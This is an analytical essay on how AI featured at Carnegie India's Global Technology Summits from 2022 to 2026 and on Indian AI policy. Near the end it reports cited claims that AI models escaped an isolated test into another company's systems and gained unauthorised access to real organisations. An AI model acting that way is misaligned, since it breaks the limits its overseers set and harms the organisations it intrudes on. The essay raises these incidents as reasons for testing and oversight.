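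A trade deal with the United States was also close by the end of June 2026, when Gor said only the last "one or 2 per cent" remained (*India-US Trade Deal Nears as AI, Defence Ties Strengthen* (2026)). But in August 2025 Washington had raised tariffs on many Indian goods to 50%, partly to punish India for buying Russian oil. In 2022, people discussing trusted partners in Delhi had mostly assumed that the danger came from countries other than the United States. After the Brussels meeting, Jaishankar named two concerns, dependence on too few producers and "volatility of market access" (*Press remarks by EAM Dr. S. Jaishankar* (2026)). The first is a common concern about China, and the second applies at least as well to the United States.

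## Artificial intelligence at the 2022 summit and in later editions

The 2022 summit had only one full panel on AI, "Responsible AI: A Strategic Imperative". It took place on 30 November, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT. The speakers had almost certainly not seen the chatbot, because the draft timetable had the panel ending at 7:30 p.m. in Delhi, which was 6 a.m. in San Francisco.

### The responsible AI panel

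In Carnegie India's final programme, the organisers noted AI's economic potential and its use in farming, health and education. They also raised concerns about a lack of transparency, gender and ethnic bias, threats to privacy, and mass surveillance. All of these problems already existed in 2022. For example, a lender's software could reject an applicant for reasons no one could explain, or a police camera could misidentify women more often than men.

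The organisers pointed for guidance to the recommendation on the ethics of AI that UNESCO's 193 member states had adopted in November 2021, and called it the first global standard on the subject. The recommendation opposes the use of AI for mass surveillance or for scoring citizens' behaviour, but it is not binding, so wide agreement on the text was poor evidence of how governments would behave. China was among the states that adopted it, but the United States was not because it had left UNESCO.

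Under Carnegie India's draft agenda, the panel was to discuss how industry and government could work together to draft broad principles for managing AI, and how they could then put those principles into practice.

The first question came rather late for India, because NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, had already published seven principles for responsible AI in February 2021. They were safety and reliability, equality, inclusion and non-discrimination, privacy and security, transparency, accountability, and the protection of "positive human values". NITI Aayog based them on the Indian constitution and published a second paper that August on how to apply them. The principles had no legal force, so the useful question for the panel was how the government would get companies and its own departments to follow them.

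Anna Roy, a senior adviser at NITI Aayog, could have answered that, and the draft agenda listed her as a speaker. The final programme lists no Indian official on the panel, but it includes Rohit Satish of ARTPARK, an AI and robotics centre at the Indian Institute of Science in Bengaluru. The organisers gave no reason for the change, and it may simply have been due to a scheduling conflict.

The other speakers were Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment; Sarah Kemp, who handled relations with foreign governments at Intel; and Samantha Hoffman of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. Matt Sheehan, a Carnegie fellow who studies Chinese AI policy, moderated. He was also scheduled to give a ten-minute talk just before the panel, but neither version of the programme gives the talk's title or subject.

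As with most of the panels, the written record contains only the description and the participants' names. It doesn't include what Sheehan and Hoffman said in Delhi, but both had already written about the subject. In a January 2022 article for Carnegie, *China's New AI Governance Initiatives Shouldn't Be Ignored*, Sheehan described how Chinese agencies were trying out rules for recommendation algorithms, technical tests for trustworthy AI, and ethics reviews. He thought other countries should study the results. Hoffman's 2019 report *Engineering Global Consent* argued that the Chinese Communist Party collects data abroad through ordinary commercial services, such as translation, and uses it to shape opinion and protect its power.

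When the panel met, police in Delhi and Hyderabad were already using facial recognition, and India had no data protection law in force. With two China specialists taking part, the panel could easily have treated mass surveillance as only a Chinese problem. An Indian official would have been the obvious person to ask about police use of facial recognition in India and the lack of a data protection law.

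### AI in the other sessions

Prashant Tandon, who runs the online pharmacy Tata 1mg, and Kashyap Chanchani of the Rainmaker Group, a financial advisory firm, discussed AI in healthcare for 20 minutes. The draft questions covered how AI could make care more personal and preventive, raise productivity and give consumers more power. None dealt with what happens when an AI system gives a patient bad advice. Because the speakers were an entrepreneur and a financier, the session was probably more about the market than about medicine.

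On the last day, the organisers put AI first in a list of technologies that had helped civilians and companies take part in the war in Ukraine, which also included facial recognition, commercial satellite images and drones. In the draft agenda, they asked the panel how to measure the balance of forces in such a war, and which international standards could keep these technologies from causing instability. This was the closest any public session came to treating AI as a threat to international security.

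None of the seven summaries of closed-door discussions by Sharma and colleagues is about AI. The health summary says that AI tools need large, complete sets of patient data, and that labelling records as hospitals collect them costs less than labelling them later. The summary on digital public goods mentions open AI models only in its definition of the term.

The most serious warning is in the biotechnology summary, which says that advances in AI and automation, combined with cheaper gene editing, could let people engineer biological systems on a large scale. Some of these tools could help an attacker make a pathogen deadlier or more resistant to vaccines. The participants discussed better laboratory rules and risk assessments for research projects, but the summary proposes no measures for the AI systems themselves.

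In the draft timetable, the AI panel, Sheehan's talk and the healthcare conversation took up 85 minutes of nearly 28 hours of public sessions, or about 5%. In their introduction to the closed-door summaries, Sharma and colleagues list eleven topics from the summit, including quantum technology and space but not AI.

Neither version of the programme mentions that people could lose control of very capable AI systems, which might resist correction and pursue goals their makers did not intend. Neither mentions AI-assisted hacking, despite a panel on cyber-resilience.

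These gaps were normal for late 2022, a year before governments held their first summit on AI safety. But the concern about control was already known. Britain's 2021 national AI strategy said the government took the long-term risk from "non-aligned" artificial general intelligence seriously, and Britain's digital secretary spoke in Delhi.

### The change after ChatGPT

A year later, AI was one of the main subjects. Carnegie India's *2023 Global Technology Summit* (2023) lists fifteen sessions with AI in their titles, compared with two in 2022. Regulation, military uses and skills each had a panel, and an Intel executive spoke about computing power. Indian officials now took part too. Abhishek Singh of the electronics ministry joined officials from the United States, Germany and Britain on a panel about the future of AI, and the head of the foreign ministry's technology division joined the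 skills panel.

A month earlier, at Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, India had joined 27 other countries and the EU in a declaration on advanced AI. The declaration warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

The organisers in Delhi were less alarmed. They introduced a panel on AI's risks by complaining that people either downplayed the risks or overstated them. Three of its six speakers worked for Meta, Google and the software company SAP. For the military panel, they wrote that "the Global North" seemed increasingly concerned about the national security risks of generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. That was an odd way to describe the concern in India, which has disputed borders with two nuclear-armed neighbours. India's disarmament ambassador, Anupam Ray, was on the panel.

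The government was less sure of its position on AI regulation than it later sounded. In March 2024 the electronics ministry told online platforms to get its permission before offering untested AI models to Indians. Start-ups and investors objected, and the ministry dropped the requirement two weeks later.

### Planning India's own AI summit

By the ninth edition, in April 2025, India was preparing to host the next in the series of international AI summits that began at Bletchley. Three of the eight closed-door sessions were on AI, according to Carnegie India's *Report 2025* (2025). They covered AI infrastructure, AI in farming, and India's plans for the AI summit.

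S. Krishnan, the most senior civil servant in the electronics ministry, gave a keynote on those plans. He described how the earlier summits had moved from worries about safety towards showing practical results, and he wanted India's to continue in that direction. It would deal with the cost of AI, the shortage of skilled people and access to computing power. The government's AI programme had already deployed 15,000 specialised AI chips. Krishnan also said India would build AI, including agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own), into its digital public infrastructure.

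The summits' names changed in the same way, from "AI Safety" at Bletchley to "AI Action" in Paris and "AI Impact" in Delhi. Henri Verdier, a French ambassador on the panel after Krishnan's keynote, called needs such as health, farming and education "existential". In debates about AI safety, the word usually refers to threats to humanity's survival.

Safety remained a concern. Participants in the closed-door session on the summit wanted India to honour the commitments made at earlier summits, and the organisers recommended an AI safety institute "rooted in democratic values". A panel on cybersecurity warned that AI was making cyberterrorism easier for people with little technical skill, but it advised against international norms specific to AI, preferring general ones that would not go out of date.

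Access to chips was a more immediate concern. In January 2025 the Biden administration had issued the "AI diffusion" rule, which limited how many advanced AI chips most countries, including India, could buy. Participants in a closed-door session with American officials wanted the United States to relax the limits and simplify the rule while keeping its main security aims. They also wanted both countries to promote American open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and to keep them free of export controls. This would help Indian developers, but a government cannot recall an open-weight model that later proves dangerous.

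On 11 December 2025 Carnegie India held an Innovation Dialogue, a separate event under the Global Technology Summit name and an official preparatory event for the AI Impact Summit. According to Carnegie India, the format is more technical and brings in engineers, start-ups and investors as well as officials. Speaking on the sidelines, Rudra Chaudhuri said discussion in the United States and China often revolves around superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He said India cared about what AI could do now for farmers, patients and students, according to The Tribune's *India's approach to AI rooted in public benefit rather than fear-driven regulation* (2025).

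His example was a service that advises 16 million farmers on their crops in 19 or 20 languages. The figure measures the service's reach, not whether the advice is right or harvests have improved. Chaudhuri thought some regulation was inevitable but did not expect the government to regulate AI while the technology was still developing.

He described the official view accurately. A month earlier, the electronics ministry had published guidelines that relied mainly on existing laws and included the principle "innovation over restraint". NITI Aayog's 2021 list had no similar principle. In February 2026, India hosted the AI Impact Summit, the first in the series held in a developing country.

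### The 2026 edition

The tenth Global Technology Summit met in New Delhi from 2 to 4 December 2026. Its theme was "Pravaah", or flow, of technology, data and ideas across borders. "AI at scale" was the first of its four subjects, according to IANS's *India to host 10th edition of Global Technology Summit from Dec 2* (2026). The day before it opened, the government expected ten closed-door sessions, more than 25 public ones, and over 350 speakers and participants.

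In 2022 Jaishankar grouped AI with nuclear technology and space as an advance that changes politics, but he later contrasted it with them. Governments and a few institutions had tightly controlled nuclear and space technology, while companies sell AI widely and open-source developers spread it further. He said there was no "Alamogordo moment" or "Sputnik moment" for AI, referring to the first atomic bomb test and the first satellite. He gave the example of the Houthis, the armed movement in Yemen, who had used AI to make up for having fewer resources (Open Magazine, *AI, innovation and geopolitics*, 2026).

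He called the result an "unstable equilibrium" and concluded that India needed stronger capabilities of its own, reliable supply chains and trusted partners. He is right that AI spreads faster than nuclear technology did, but a few companies, mostly American and Chinese, still build the most capable models. An armed group can use AI without being able to build it, and for now India is also more a user of frontier models than a builder of them.

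Cuéllar, who had been on the 2022 panel, returned as chief global affairs officer of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. He said India must be part of the debate over AI, which the United States and China should not settle alone. He also said democracies should stay at the frontier "even if that sometimes means export controls", because a model that finds software flaws can also help people exploit them, according to Business Standard's *India must be at the table in the AI debate* (2026).

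The security argument is serious, but India has reason to be wary of it. The diffusion rule, which the Trump administration has since scrapped, put limits on India even though it is a democracy. Export controls on rivals would also suit an American company like Anthropic.

Cuéllar's panel was about digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it depends on. Two speakers expressed views that fit what their employers sell. Kishore Balaji of IBM said India did not need to build everything itself and could combine foreign infrastructure with its own data and models. Linda Griffin of Mozilla, which makes open-source software, warned that closed systems create dependence and told governments to consider what it would cost to change suppliers.

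Independent research supports at least Balaji's main point. In *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, a Carnegie study of India and the United Arab Emirates, Joshi (2026) concluded that complete sovereignty is unrealistic for most countries, but that they need not depend on the United States or China. Griffin's test is probably the more useful one for governments, because they can work out the cost of leaving a supplier before signing the contract.

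### Adoption and severe risks

Several AI company leaders called for slower development in 2026, but India's government continued to emphasize adoption. In September, Jaishankar told the UN General Assembly that each nation has a right to shape its own AI "ecosystem". He also warned that misuse could worsen bias and weaken mutual respect, according to Prokerala's *Jaishankar backs national control over AI at UN* (2026).

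Analysts in CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) defended India's priorities, arguing that spreading the use of AI and managing the consequences are more urgent there because India is not pushing the frontier. An Indian law against training the most powerful models would affect hardly anyone, because the companies that train them are elsewhere. Delay would also deprive people of useful help, such as advice this season for a farmer in her own language, or answers for a patient far from a hospital who may have no doctor to ask. India's few specialists in AI regulation may do more good by checking the systems that help decide who gets a loan or a welfare payment.

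But a country that stays behind the frontier can still be harmed by accidents there, and the victim could as easily be an Indian bank as a foreign company. Mithun MK (2026), in *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not*, pointed to OpenAI models that escaped an isolated test in July and got into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations.

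Mithun MK was sceptical about predictions of human extinction and based his argument on failures that had already happened. India had just hosted the BRICS group, which includes China and Russia, and he complained that its leaders had recognised AI's risks without asking for any restraint in developing the most powerful models. He wanted India to propose a temporary pause that outsiders could verify. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies, and governments would agree in advance which capabilities should trigger more tests or a halt. He added that a pause must not become a way for American and Chinese companies to protect their lead.

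India could not impose such a pause, and China might not have agreed to one. Asking for evaluators and incident reports is more realistic, because India would give up little by asking and AI companies want Indian customers enough to listen.

India's own plans strengthen the case for testing. If AI agents can use Aadhaar and UPI, as Krishnan's plan might eventually allow, a flaw in a foreign model could disrupt payments or welfare for millions of people, so someone in India needs to be able to test the models before they are adopted on that scale.

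In January 2025 the government announced an AI safety institute that would be a network of universities and other partners. Yet in October 2026 the Hindustan Times opinion piece *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026) still called for one, warning that if India waits, others will define what AI safety means for developing countries. The experts in Deccan Chronicle's *India Should Build Own AI Safety Framework, Not Copy US Pact* (2026) wanted rules designed for India on deepfakes, cyberattacks and other AI risks. A well-staffed institute could serve both sides of the argument by checking whether a farming service gives sound advice in Odia and whether a new model helps criminals break into banks.
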